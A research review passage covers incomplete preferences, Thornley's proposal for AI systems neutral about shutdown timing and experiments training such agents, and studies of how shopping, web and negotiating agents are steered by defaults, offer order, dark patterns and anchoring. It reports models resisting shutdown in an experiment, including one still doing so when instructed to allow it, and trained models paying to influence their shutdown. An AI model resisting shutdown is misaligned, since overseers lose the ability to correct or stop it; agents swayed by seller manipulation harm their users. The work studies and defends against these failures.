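| What the agent must know | Only what it has and the current offer | The possible later offers, and which better options it has given up |
| How a counterparty can still steer it | By choosing the starting point or the order of offers, or by blocking a route | By choosing which options to include, hiding later offers, or influencing how the agent picks among unranked plans |

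The last entry matters in practice if an agent that cannot rank its options takes whichever comes first, and experiments have found that the order of options affects what deployed models choose.

### Whether planning makes preferences complete

The pizza example also shows why Wentworth was not convinced. An agent that plans ahead won't refuse both swaps, because accepting both is better for John and for David. It may choose any of the other three policies, but once it has chosen, it acts as if it had a complete ranking.

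Petersen didn't see this as a problem, and compared the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking, an observer can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have gone the other way. Wentworth replied that safety depends on what an AI system does after choosing. If it arbitrarily picks a plan in which nobody switches it off, it may then stop anyone from doing so. Petersen answered that Thornley's proposal contains further conditions to prevent this, but had not yet worked out how they would combine with the new rule.

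Unforeseen offers could also narrow an agent's choices over time. Petersen's result limits this effect for agents whose options fall into separate groups, with a ranking inside each group and none between groups. However many unforeseen offers come, such an agent can still choose among at least as many options as there are groups. The result doesn't cover the traveller, because she ranks the (1,1) hotel below both (2,5) and (6,3) but can't rank those two against each other. It fits Thornley's proposal better, which groups outcomes by how long an AI system runs.

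### AI systems that accept being switched off

Thornley's *The shutdown problem* proposes incomplete preferences as a safety feature for AI systems. A system that prefers to keep running has a reason to stop people from switching it off, and one that prefers to be off has a reason to make them do it. Thornley therefore suggests training systems to have no preference between running for different lengths of time, but still prefer better results to worse ones for any given length.

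Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proves that this, together with other conditions, implies a rule called Neutrality+. Roughly, the agent adds up the value of each option over the possible shutdown times and ignores how likely each time is.

For example, suppose an AI system's work is worth 2 if someone switches it off early and 4 if they do so late. The system could block the switch, which would reduce the value by 1 in either case but cut the chance of an early shutdown from 90 to 10 percent. An ordinary maximiser expects 2.2 from just doing its job and 2.8 from blocking the switch, so it blocks the switch. A system that follows Neutrality+ compares 2 + 4 with 1 + 3 and just does its job.

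The people in charge can then decide when the system stops, much as the booking site decides which hotel the traveller gets. Here, the design is meant to give them that influence. But the system would have no more reason to resist an intruder who gained control of the switch than to resist the people in charge, so someone would have to guard the switch by other means.

### Training agents to be neutral

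In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) first tried the idea on simple agents that collected coins in a single small grid. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended it to many grids and to a language model in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. In one grid, the agent has two moves before shutdown, enough to reach a coin worth 2. It can instead press a button that gives it a third move, enough to reach a coin worth 4. The researchers wanted it to press the button half the time and to collect the most valuable coin it could reach either way.

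Ordinary rewards would teach the agent to press the button every time. Cullen and colleagues instead put it in the same grid repeatedly, without letting it remember its earlier choices, and reduced its reward for lengths it had already chosen often. They multiplied its reward by

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k),

where i is the number of the current round, a is how often the agent has already chosen this length, k is the number of available lengths and λ is 0.9. If the agent has chosen the longer run three times and the shorter one once, the multiplier in the fifth round is 0.9 for the longer run and about 1.11 for the shorter one. Since it can't remember which it has chosen more often, it does best by choosing at random.

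On grids they had not seen in training, two kinds of agent collected 74 and 75 percent of the coin value available for the length they chose, scoring 11 and 18 percent higher than agents trained with ordinary rewards. Their neutrality scores were 0.75 and 0.77, on a scale where 1 means an even split between two lengths. The language model, which chose from written descriptions of similar grids, scored 0.96 for neutrality and always collected the best coin.

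A post by the same team, also titled *Towards shutdownable agents*, describes a harder test, in which language models could pay to influence when shutdown happened. Training cut the average chance of paying from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model. The training therefore carried over only partly to an unfamiliar situation. A system that still pays to influence its shutdown in nearly a third of cases does not reliably leave the decision to others.

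These agents all choose at random between unranked options instead of following the status quo rule and keeping what they have, so the experiments don't show whether a trained system would resist a money pump. Researchers could test that by giving it a holding and offering it a series of swaps like the traveller's, with some of the later offers hidden.

### What neutrality costs

Thorstad (2026) objects in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that neutral agents perform badly when more time would be useful. In the grid with the two coins, an ordinary agent presses the button and collects 4 every time, while a neutral one collects 3 on average. If the more distant coin were worth 100, the averages would be 100 and 51. Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness doesn't count this loss, because it compares an agent only with the best result for the run length it chose. They acknowledge this,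 but reply that an agent that always chose the longer run would have the kind of preference that can lead it to resist shutdown.

Whether the loss is worth accepting depends partly on how much AI systems would resist shutdown without such training. Thorstad discusses an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which thirteen models solved maths problems and learned partway through that they were about to be shut down. The three most capable models avoided shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of trials. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced this to 2 percent or less for two of them, but only to 72 percent for the third, Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply.

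Thorstad concludes that the experiment is not strong evidence that models resist when both the request and the reasons for it are clear. He adds that understanding the causes of resistance could help developers avoid giving up performance unnecessarily. Clearer instructions may be enough for a model that has misunderstood what its users want, but they would not help with one that understood the request and preferred to keep running. Thornley's proposal is meant to prevent that second case.

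## Defaults, offer order and dark patterns against shopping and web agents, from 2025

If a traveller can't rank the hotels on a booking site, the site can decide which one she gets by choosing the order of its offers. Online shops may have similar influence over the AI systems that now shop for people. A language-model agent is an AI system that uses a large language model to take actions such as browsing, buying or bargaining. A web agent is one that works in a browser. It reads the page from a screenshot or the underlying code, picks a next step, clicks or types, and repeats this until it judges the task finished.

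Consumer versions of these agents can buy as well as browse. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) report in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* that OpenAI announced in September 2025 that users could buy products inside ChatGPT. Such agents could be easier to manipulate than people, who vary in how they respond to a default or a low-stock message. Reusens, Goethals and Martens (2026) suggest in *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* that demand from agents may be more uniform, because a few models with similar training serve many customers. A page design that works on one copy of a model will probably work on the others.

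### Defaults and suggestions in a points game

Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025), in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, had eight language models play a game that other researchers had designed for people. Each round offered several baskets of prizes. The player knew what each kind of prize was worth but not how many of each kind a basket held, and lost 2 points for each number it chose to see. Half of the rounds began with a default basket, which the player could accept or decline.

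People ended up with that basket 51 percent of the time without the offer and 88 percent with it. When given the offer, GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3 Haiku took it almost every time, even when another basket was better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro took it about as often as people did.

Always accepting the default was a reasonable policy in this game, because the default was the basket with the most prizes and taking it saved the cost of looking. Models that did so earned about 180 points on average, compared with about 175 for people. A seller, however, would have no reason to choose such a generous default.

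Suggestions did more harm. In some rounds, the game recommended a basket at random and revealed its largest number for free. People took the suggestion 37 percent of the time, and the models took it between 62 and 99 percent of the time. GPT-4o earned about 171 points without suggestions, as many as people did, but less than 160 with them, while people's earnings hardly changed. Asking the models to reason step by step, or showing them examples of human play, did not remove these effects.

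### Preselected groceries

Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, tested newer models in a setting closer to ordinary shopping. They sent 3,600 agents to a simulated online supermarket with six categories, such as milk and pasta, and two products in each. They told each agent that the user was planning a meal for friends and asked it to select its preferred product in each category, which produced 21,600 choices.

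A third of the agents saw the products without any influence. For another third, the shop had preselected one product in each category. The rest saw a label saying that one product had the highest customer satisfaction in its category. The researchers favoured one set of products for half of the agents and the other set for the rest, so agents that ignored the influence would pick the favoured product about half the time. They ran each of six models with reasoning (writing out intermediate steps before acting) switched off and with it set to high.

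Without any influence, agents chose the target product about 50 percent of the time. Preselection raised this to 92 percent without reasoning and 86 percent with it. The satisfaction label raised it to 96 percent without reasoning and 98 percent with it. These figures are averages, and the estimates for individual models vary widely.

| Model | Preselected, no reasoning | Preselected, high reasoning | Label, no reasoning | Label, high reasoning |
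|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 84% | 73% | 100% | 99% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 89% | 88% | 91% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | 48% | 98% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 93% | 88% | 83% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 99% | 97% | 100% |

Reasoning eliminated the effect of preselection on Gemini 3.5 Flash but barely changed the behavior of three of the other models. All three companies have since released newer models, which may respond differently.

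Halimeh and colleagues conclude that reasoning redirects influence on agents rather than protecting them from it, moving it from defaults towards social proof, which is information about what other people choose or like. This shift can be read more favourably, because a satisfaction rating, unlike most pre-ticked boxes, is evidence about quality. An agent that thinks longer and then gives less weight to the box and more to the rating is behaving like a careful shopper, provided that the rating is true.

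The users also stated no preference between the products, so the experiment shows how agents break ties, and not how much their users lose.

The brands still stand to gain a lot from being preselected. Suppose a brand of milk earns $1 on each carton, and half of the agents choose it when nothing is preselected, but 92% choose it when it is. The brand then earns an average of 50 cents per visit without the preselection and 92 cents with it, so it would pay the shop up to 42 cents per visit to be preselected. The shop would then tend to preselect the brand with the highest margin, which may not be the one the user would prefer. Researchers could measure the harm by telling agents that the user wants the cheapest milk, preselecting a more expensive one, and widening the price gap until the agents switch.

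Agents could produce these results without being loss averse. A model may take the ticked box as advice from the shop, much as many employees took a default pension rate as a recommendation. It may also treat that part of the task as already done.

### First offers in a simulated market

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market in which customers' agents search for businesses, ask them questions, receive offers and pay. Each customer wants certain dishes or services and certain amenities, such as outdoor seating. An offer missing even one of these is worth nothing to the customer.

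Agents took the first offer they received 60 to 100 percent of the time and rarely took the third. In some tests, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time. GPT-4.1, the least affected model, took the first offer from a contractor 60 percent of the time and the third 13 percent. A business's place in the search results mattered much less. When three identical businesses were listed, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each about equally often.

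An agent that pays for the first acceptable offer loses the main protection of the status quo rule, because it never compares that offer with later ones.

Suppose three restaurants sell the same meal, and each one's price is equally likely to be $10, $12 or $14. An agent that takes the first offer pays $12 on average, while one that picks the cheapest of the three pays about $10.67. A restaurant that knows it will answer first has no reason to charge less than $14. Bansal and colleagues warn that businesses in such a market could gain more from replying quickly than from improving what they sell.

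As the number of businesses in agents' search results rose from 3 to 100, customers' total gain fell by about 4 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers suspect that longer lists led agents to contact more unsuitable businesses, whose poor offers arrived early. Long lists may also have confused the models. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they could see.

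Some businesses in the same market used false social proof, claiming invented awards or popularity, or appealed to fear of loss by warning that eating at competitors was dangerous. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost completely unaffected, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly ignored such claims. GPT-4o and two small open models paid the dishonest businesses more often. Stronger models may therefore be harder to fool with wild claims in a restaurant's description, but they would have less reason to suspect a false satisfaction label from the shop itself.

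### Position on the page

The search test used identical businesses, so it could not show whether position outweighs price. Allouah and colleagues showed agents a mock shop with eight products in two rows of four and asked them to choose one for a typical person. In 500 scenarios for each of eight categories, including toothpaste and washing machines, they shuffled the products' positions and randomly changed their prices, ratings, review counts and badges.

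All three models favoured the top row but preferred different columns. The table shows the study's estimates of how often each model would choose a product in its most and least favoured positions if all eight products were identical. Without a position effect, every figure would be 12.5 percent.

| Model | Most favoured position | Chosen there | Least favoured position | Chosen there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
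| Claude Sonnet 4 | Top row, second column | 27% | Bottom row, first column | 3% |
| GPT-4.1 | Top row, first column | 37% | Bottom row, third column | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Top row, third column | 20% | Bottom row, second column | 6% |

Moving a product from the bottom row to the top offset roughly a doubling of its price for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, and a price increase of about 17 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The effects persisted when agents received the products as a plain text list, so they did not come from the look of the page.

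These estimates come from choices between products that differed in several ways. When the listings were identical except that one was slightly cheaper, GPT-4.1 failed to pick the cheapest one only about 9 percent of the time. Older models did worse, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed a 1 percent discount in more than 63 percent of trials. Position seems to matter most when the best choice isn't obvious, which is also when a user would be least likely to notice a poor choice.

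For a product with a 10 percent chance of being chosen, an "Overall Pick" badge raised that chance to between 20 and 43 percent, depending on the model, and a "Sponsored" tag lowered it to between 8 and 9 percent. Low-stock messages either had no clear effect or made agents slightly less likely to choose the product. These messages are among the most common dark patterns on shopping sites, so some tricks meant for people may not work on agents.

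Smaller models can depend far more on order. In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) gave 28 models 3,600 choices between hotels in New York City, presenting each choice in both orders. Five small models picked the first hotel 88 to 100 percent of the time, so a site that controlled the order could largely determine which hotel they picked. The other 23 responded to the hotels' features to some extent, although one of them still picked the first hotel 81 percent of the time.

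The models that did compare hotels weighed price against quality very differently. Given the same choices, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini at $393. At a price of around $250, GPT-5.4 would pay about $107 more for one extra point of review score, and GPT-5.4 Nano, its smallest version, would pay about $500 more. A user who doesn't say how much quality is worth to her gets whatever trade-off the model makes, and a site that can identify the model could set its prices accordingly.

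A model's position preferences can change suddenly. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top row. A shop that had arranged its pages around the preview would have had to rearrange them, though it could test a new layout on the agent cheaply.

### A platform and sellers that learn separately

Shops and their suppliers could learn to exploit these habits without knowing they exist. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) simulates a platform, six sellers and an agent that shops for everyone. The platform decides how much weight to give quality and sellers' payments when ranking products, and which products get a badge. Each seller decides how much to pay for a good position and how heavily to tailor its product description to the agent. The platform and sellers never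 communicate. Over 20,000 rounds, each tries different tactics and learns to repeat those that raised its own profit.

The agent is a formula rather than a language model, with biases based on studies such as one by Allouah and colleagues. A customer's gain is the product's quality minus its price.

| Who adapts | Customer's average gain | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, and the platform ranks by quality | 0.303 | – |
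| Sellers only | 0.333 | +10% |
| Platform only | 0.222 | −27% |
| Platform and sellers | 0.191 | −37% |

Sellers that adapt on their own don't harm customers, because the best sellers earn the most per sale and can spend the most on their descriptions. The platform harms customers when it sells the top positions, because sellers of poor products can then buy higher places. The worst seller's share of sales rises from 5.5 to 18.6 percent. In a further test with fixed rankings, sellers' tactics hurt customers only when the platform ignored quality completely, and did no harm when quality made up at least a third of the ranking.

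The platform profits from this, but the sellers as a group earn less than before because they spend so much competing for position. Each keeps paying because it would lose sales if it alone stopped. Competition authorities usually look for an agreement between firms, and there isn't one here.

The size of the loss depends heavily on how Affonso set up the agent. Position can add up to 1.3 to a product's appeal, while differences in quality and price add less than 0.1. With those weights, an agent without biases would choose almost at random and leave customers with a gain of about 0.14, less than they get when everyone exploits the biased agent. Customers do so well in the honest market partly because the agent favours the top position and the platform puts the best product there. Removing the bias would therefore help customers only if the agent also became better at judging quality.

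Human supervision helped in the simulation but was not enough. When customers independently overrode half of the agent's recommendations, they still lost 15 percent.

### Dark patterns against web agents

Ersoy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents*, built a shopping site, a news site, a streaming service and a health portal, with 14 dark patterns that they could switch on or off. One pattern added a warranty to the basket without asking, and another made cookies easy to accept and hard to refuse. Six web agents carried out tasks on these sites, such as buying the best-reviewed water bottle. When one dark pattern was present, agents fell for it 41 percent of the time on average.

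| Agent | Fell for the dark pattern | Finished the task but fell for it | Finished the task and avoided it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skyvern | 72% | 41% | 16% |
| BrowserUse | 69% | 46% | 14% |
| DoBrowser | 46% | 30% | 16% |
| VisualWebArena | 31% | 6% | 13% |
| WebArena | 15% | 5% | 18% |
| Agent-E | 12% | 8% | 22% |

The agents that were best at completing tasks also fell for the most dark patterns. Skyvern and BrowserUse completed more than 70 percent of their tasks when there were no dark patterns, and they tended to click through anything that blocked their progress. WebArena completed only 31 percent, and weak agents sometimes avoided a dark pattern at checkout because they never reached it.

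Even among finished tasks, BrowserUse fell for the dark pattern about 77 percent of the time and WebArena about 22 percent, so failure to finish tasks doesn't fully explain the difference. WebArena may have finished only the easier tasks, however. All six agents in this test used the same model, GPT-4o, so the gap must come from the software around it, such as how it reads the page and what instructions it gives the model. Developers may be able to make agents safer without waiting for a better model.

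Obstruction worked best, at 52 percent, and hidden additions such as the warranty were least effective, at 34 percent. Obstruction was also among the most effective designs in the identity-theft experiment with people. The tasks differed too much to tell whether people or agents are easier to trick.

Some dark patterns that failed against an agent on their own succeeded when others were present. A developer who tests an agent against one trick at a time could therefore miss the kind of cumulative harm the FTC alleged in the Amazon case. GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones may do better, or they may do worse if greater skill at finishing tasks carries the same risk.

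### Defences

Warnings help only a little. When Allouah and colleagues told agents to ignore a product's position, the effect of position barely changed. Ersoy and colleagues tried increasingly specific warnings about dark patterns. The most effective ones, which gave step-by-step instructions for avoiding a particular trick, reduced the rate at which agents fell for it by only about 32 percent on average. A user could give such instructions only by knowing in advance which trick the site would use.

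Stating what the user wants works better, at least when the requirement is definite. The newest models in the mock shop made almost no mistakes when the instructions set a budget or named a colour or brand. A vaguer instruction to put price first made agents more sensitive to price and reduced the effect of the "Overall Pick" badge, but some of the position effect remained. A request for the cheapest whole milk under $3 gives the shop less room to influence the choice than a request for milk.

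A developer can also have the agent shuffle the options before the model sees them. Sellers then gain nothing by competing for the top position, because every product is equally likely to land there. But shuffling doesn't improve the model's judgement, and it discards any useful information in an honest ranking. Customers could be worse off in a market like the one Affonso simulated, where the agent relies heavily on a ranking by quality to find good products.

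It may be better to ask the model twice, with the options in opposite orders, as Kireyev did to detect bias. If it picks the same hotel both times, something other than the order decided the choice. If it picks different hotels, the agent can apply a rule the user has set, such as taking the cheaper one, or ask the user. The five models that nearly always took the first hotel would usually switch hotels when the order was reversed, so their bias would be easy to spot.

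When offers arrive one at a time, the agent could wait for a minimum number of them before paying. That would save the restaurant customer in the earlier example about $1.33 on average. But some models chose worse when they had more businesses to consider, so it may be safer to have the language model record each offer's price and whether it meets the user's requirements. Ordinary software would then pick the cheapest offer that does. This is less useful for qualities that are hard to put on a checklist, such as a sofa's comfort.

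Halimeh and colleagues recommend that an agent also check what it is about to do against what the user asked for before it does anything important. At a checkout, the agent could remove any item the user hadn't requested or ask her about it. This would catch the unwanted warranty but not the cookies the agent had accepted when it entered the site.

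## Anchoring and framing in negotiating AI agents, from 2023

Several of the shopping agents in the previous section paid for the first acceptable offer. An agent that can bargain may do better, but it still has to respond to someone's opening price. In 2023, Yao Fu and colleagues had language models haggle over the price of a balloon. In 2024, Federico Bianchi and colleagues released NegotiationArena, a set of bargaining games, and found strong anchoring in the models of the time.

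### Two models bargaining over a price

In the usual test, one model plays a seller with a private cost and another plays a buyer with a private maximum price. They exchange offers until one accepts or they run out of turns. To compare games with different limits, researchers convert each price p into a position between them,

(p − c)/(v − c),

where c is the seller's cost and v is what the item is worth to the buyer. At 0 the buyer gets the whole gain from trade, and at 1 the seller does.

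In *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025), Ríos, Manrique and colleagues repeated this test with newer models. In 100 games, each model bargained against a copy of itself, with costs drawn from 20 to 40 and buyers' values from 60 to 80. The seller always opened. The rank correlation between the opening and final positions was 0.78 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A correlation of 1 would mean that games with higher openings always ended higher.

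These figures probably overstate the anchoring. Both positions depend on the same cost and value, so they can move together even when the prices stay the same. Suppose every game opened at 50 and ended at 45. With a cost of 20 and a value of 60, the opening position is 0.75 and the final one about 0.63. With a cost of 40 and a value of 80, they fall to 0.25 and about 0.13. This is a realistic worry because the sellers often did open at 50, whatever their costs. To find out whether a higher opening causes a higher price, researchers have to change the opening themselves.

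### Raising the opening price

In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) told some seller agents to open above their target price. They ran 322 negotiations over Craigslist items in each condition. The higher opening raised the final price by about 27 percent of the gap between the buyer's and seller's target prices when both agents were GPT-4o, and by about 44 percent when both were Llama 3.

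In one example, the seller of an apartment had a target of $2,550 and the buyer a target of $1,530. An ordinary seller opened at $2,550 and settled for $2,150, while a seller given the instruction opened at $2,750 and settled for $2,450. The buyer who paid $2,450 gave higher satisfaction scores for the process and the relationship. Takenami and colleagues suggest that buyers see bringing down a high price as a success, though this buyer got a smaller discount than the other, $300 compared with $400. A company that judged its agents by their own reports could easily miss that they were overpaying.

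Some buyers also received a warning that the seller would open high. The table shows how much the high opening raised the final price, as a share of the gap between the targets. QwQ is a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5.

| Buyer | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27% | 22% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 28% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5 | 29% | 14% |
| QwQ (reasoning) | 18% | 0% |

Takenami and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models less prone to anchoring. That holds for QwQ, but o1 was no less affected than GPT-4o until it received the warning. The researchers also gave the agents random personalities and found no link between personality and how far the opening offer moved a buyer.

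*MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the opening price of a camera was raised from $520 to $550, the average final price rose by $12.50 for a Gemini 1.5 Pro buyer, $14.80 for Gemini 1.0 Pro and $5.40 for Gemini 1.5 Flash. When the buyer moved first, Gemini 1.5 Pro paid $9.50 less than after the $520 opening and Gemini 1.0 Pro paid $20.70 less, but Gemini 1.5 Flash paid $9.60 more. The same figures appeared earlier in *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (2025), and the models are older than both papers.

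Opening offers still matter in more recent work. *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026) compared two ways of having Qwen and DeepSeek buyers think before they negotiate. On an item listed at $1,000, buyers using one method opened about $37 lower and paid about $20 less than those using the other.

The largest test of newer models suggests that who opens matters less than how patient each agent is told to be. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 supply-contract negotiations with nine models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max. They attribute 90 percent of the explained variation in how the two sides split the gains to the patience set in the prompts, and only part of the remaining 10 percent to who made the first proposal. This comparison does not cover how high the opening offer was.

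### When a high price is evidence

A high opening offer may give an agent, like a person, useful evidence about the seller's cost. Suppose half of sellers have a cost of $300 and the other half $400. The high-cost sellers always open at $550, and the low-cost sellers do so half the time. A buyer that hears $550 should raise its estimate of the cost from $350 to about $367. But if every seller is instructed to open at $550, the offer carries no information about cost, and a buyer that knows this should keep its estimate at $350.

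The warned buyers in the Craigslist negotiations were close to this second position. They had been told that the seller had inflated the price, so a buyer that fully corrected for this would have paid no more than usual. QwQ did so, but the other models still paid more. Some of the remaining effect could come from the sellers, since an instruction to open high may also make a seller hold out longer. The buyers also had a target price but no walk-away price, so they had no firm limit to compare with the offer.

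Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, had agents negotiate ten terms of a car sale, such as price, colour and warranty. In 123 sales of the same type of car, the first price named strongly predicted the final price, while how much each agent cared about price predicted it only weakly. If the opening had worked mainly by revealing the seller's priorities, the final price should also have followed those priorities. The result suggests anchoring, although the agents again chose their own openings.

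*TERMS-Bench* (2026) offers a way to separate the two explanations. Its simulated counterpart has a hidden limit and opens at a random distance from it. Researchers could compare negotiations with the same limit but different openings, and check whether an agent moves further than the evidence justifies.

### Whether language models are loss-averse

Anchoring doesn't require loss aversion, and most models show little of it when they choose between bets. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) gave nine models, including GPT-5.2, Grok 4.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, choices between a coin flip and a certain amount. Their estimates of λ, the weight given to losses relative to gains, ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, compared with an average of about 2 in studies of people.

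When the models instead rated how single outcomes would feel, most rated gains more strongly than equal losses. Gemini 3 Flash put gains of £6 to £12 at the top of the scale, but losses of the same size only about halfway down the negative side. When two of the models also rated all the outcomes together, this difference disappeared or slightly reversed. The ratings are only outputs, and they did not reliably help explain the models' choices.

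An agent that weighs losses and gains about equally (λ near 1) may be hard to exploit through loss aversion, but it may choose badly for a user who is loss averse. It would accept an even chance of winning $150 or losing $100, but a user who weighs losses twice as heavily as gains would refuse it.

Models can still respond strongly to whether the same outcomes are worded as gains or losses. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) gave models a safe option and a risky one. With no further information, they chose the safe option 83 to 100 percent of the time under gain wording and 5 to 70 percent under loss wording. The gap was smallest for Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 27 percentage points, and largest for Llama 4 Maverick, at 79.

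When the models had access to four cards of additional information, the gap fell to 10 points or less for four models and to 32 for Llama 4 Maverick, but rose slightly for GPT-4o-mini, from 60 to 66. A seller's summary could therefore influence an agent more than a full report of the same facts.

These gaps don't contradict the low estimates of λ, because diminishing sensitivity alone can produce them.

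### Copying biases from text

In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) argue that models copy human biases they read about, even when the text labels them as biases. They tested GPT-4o and Qwen2.5, running each model 100 separate times in each condition.

The models first read about two invented currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas. Some then read that people preferred 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas, and leaned towards Tenits in their own choices. Others read that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, which shows only that people like more money, yet these models leaned towards Tenits about as strongly. The effect shrank when following the stated preference was expensive. In the first version, the preference influenced 37.5 percent of runs when following it cost nothing and 17 percent when following it halved the expected payment.

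Another study gave models a description of an invented experiment in which people accepted or refused coin-flip bets. After reading about loss-averse participants, GPT-4o made choices that implied a λ of about 1.24, compared with 1.07 after reading about people who favoured gains. For Qwen2.5, the figures were 1.74 and about 0.93. Changing the stated number of participants from 43 to 10,583 made almost no difference.

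Finally, some prompts included abstracts of real research. GPT-4o's λ was 1.09 without an abstract and 1.79 with the abstract of the meta-analysis by Brown and colleagues, which reports an average of nearly 2. With an abstract reporting 1.07, it was 1.04. But the prompt included an instruction to use only the information provided, so the models may have just been following instructions. The studies show that text in a prompt can change a model's choices, but they don't show that similar text in its training data caused its original biases.

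The cause of a bias affects how it can be removed. A copied habit may disappear with further training or a change of prompt. When GPT-4o answered all the bets together instead of one at a time, reading about other people's choices affected only the bet with equal gains and losses. But if a new prompt can remove the habit, text from a counterparty could also bring it back.

A habit that earns rewards in training is likely to be harder to change. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a buyer that learned by trial and error to open with a very low offer and concede in small steps. In one negotiation, it had a budget of $56 and paid $30 for a product that had cost the seller $23.24. More training of the same kind would strengthen this behaviour, and an instruction to open with a moderate offer would conflict with what the training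 rewarded.

### Limits, estimates and fixed schedules

A user can protect an agent by fixing a reservation price, the worst price it may accept, before the negotiation starts. In the supply-contract negotiations, the weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side 19.2 percent of the time. The rate was 0.6 percent for the middle group and zero for the strongest. For weaker models, Liang and Xu recommend using ordinary software to check each deal and block the bad ones.

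A price limit does not stop anchoring within the acceptable range. If a buyer's limit is $500, the software would block a deal at $510 but would not stop an opening offer from raising the final price from $430 to $480. The camera buyers paid up to $15 more after a higher opening, even though they had a maximum price. The limit also has to stay secret. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) found that sellers using some small OpenAI models often revealed theirs early, despite instructions not to. Keeping the exact limit only in the checking software would prevent this, but the model would then have less to guide its offers.

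Recording an independent estimate before the first offer could help with prices inside the limit, but none of these negotiation experiments tested this. Thinking about the opponent's limits protected people in earlier studies, but knowing more about the other side didn't reliably help the car-sale agents. When only the seller knew the buyer's priorities, the seller did slightly worse and the buyer did better. Making agents write down what they would give and ask for before each offer did not make deals more efficient. A direct test would randomise the seller's opening offer and have half of the buyers record an estimate before seeing it.

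An agent that follows a fixed schedule makes offers that don't depend on the opening offer. Oh and colleagues tested a schedule that raised the buyer's offer steadily from 50 to 100 percent of its budget. In single-product markets with a DeepSeek-V3.2 seller, buyers using it reached a deal only 36 percent of the time, compared with 96 percent when the model chose its own offers. A more flexible formula may lose fewer deals. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026) describes one that bases the pace of concessions on how much room there is to bargain. An agent using it reached agreement with 75.8 percent of language-model carriers.

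### Correcting the model

Telling a model to avoid a bias can make it less accurate. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that corrective instructions lowered accuracy by 4.4 percent on a group of judgement biases that includes anchoring and favouring the status quo. Adjusting the models' internal activations reduced biased answers by 26 to 32 percent across several kinds of bias. For judgement biases, however, this adjustment lowered Qwen2.5's performance on other tasks by up to 19 percentage points. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which users of most commercial models don't have.

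Feedback on results is more promising, but it depends on how the results are scored. Oh and colleagues gave buyers a score that combined their share of the gain, the reduction from the seller's opening price and how closely the purchase matched what they wanted. Across six models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, this feedback raised the average score from 1.58 to 1.75 in single-product markets. Training a small open model on negotiations that people had preferred barely changed its score with one product, but raised it from 0.99 to 1.46 with several.

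These tests did not vary the opening price, and the score rewards a discount from an inflated opening price. Suppose a product costs the seller $350 and is worth $500 to the buyer. With the benchmark's weights, a buyer that pays $465 after a $650 opening scores slightly higher than one that pays $450 after a $550 opening. An agent trained on this score could learn to value discounts like a shopper impressed by a "was" price. If the score were based only on the product's worth to the buyer minus the price, the buyer that paid $450 would score higher.
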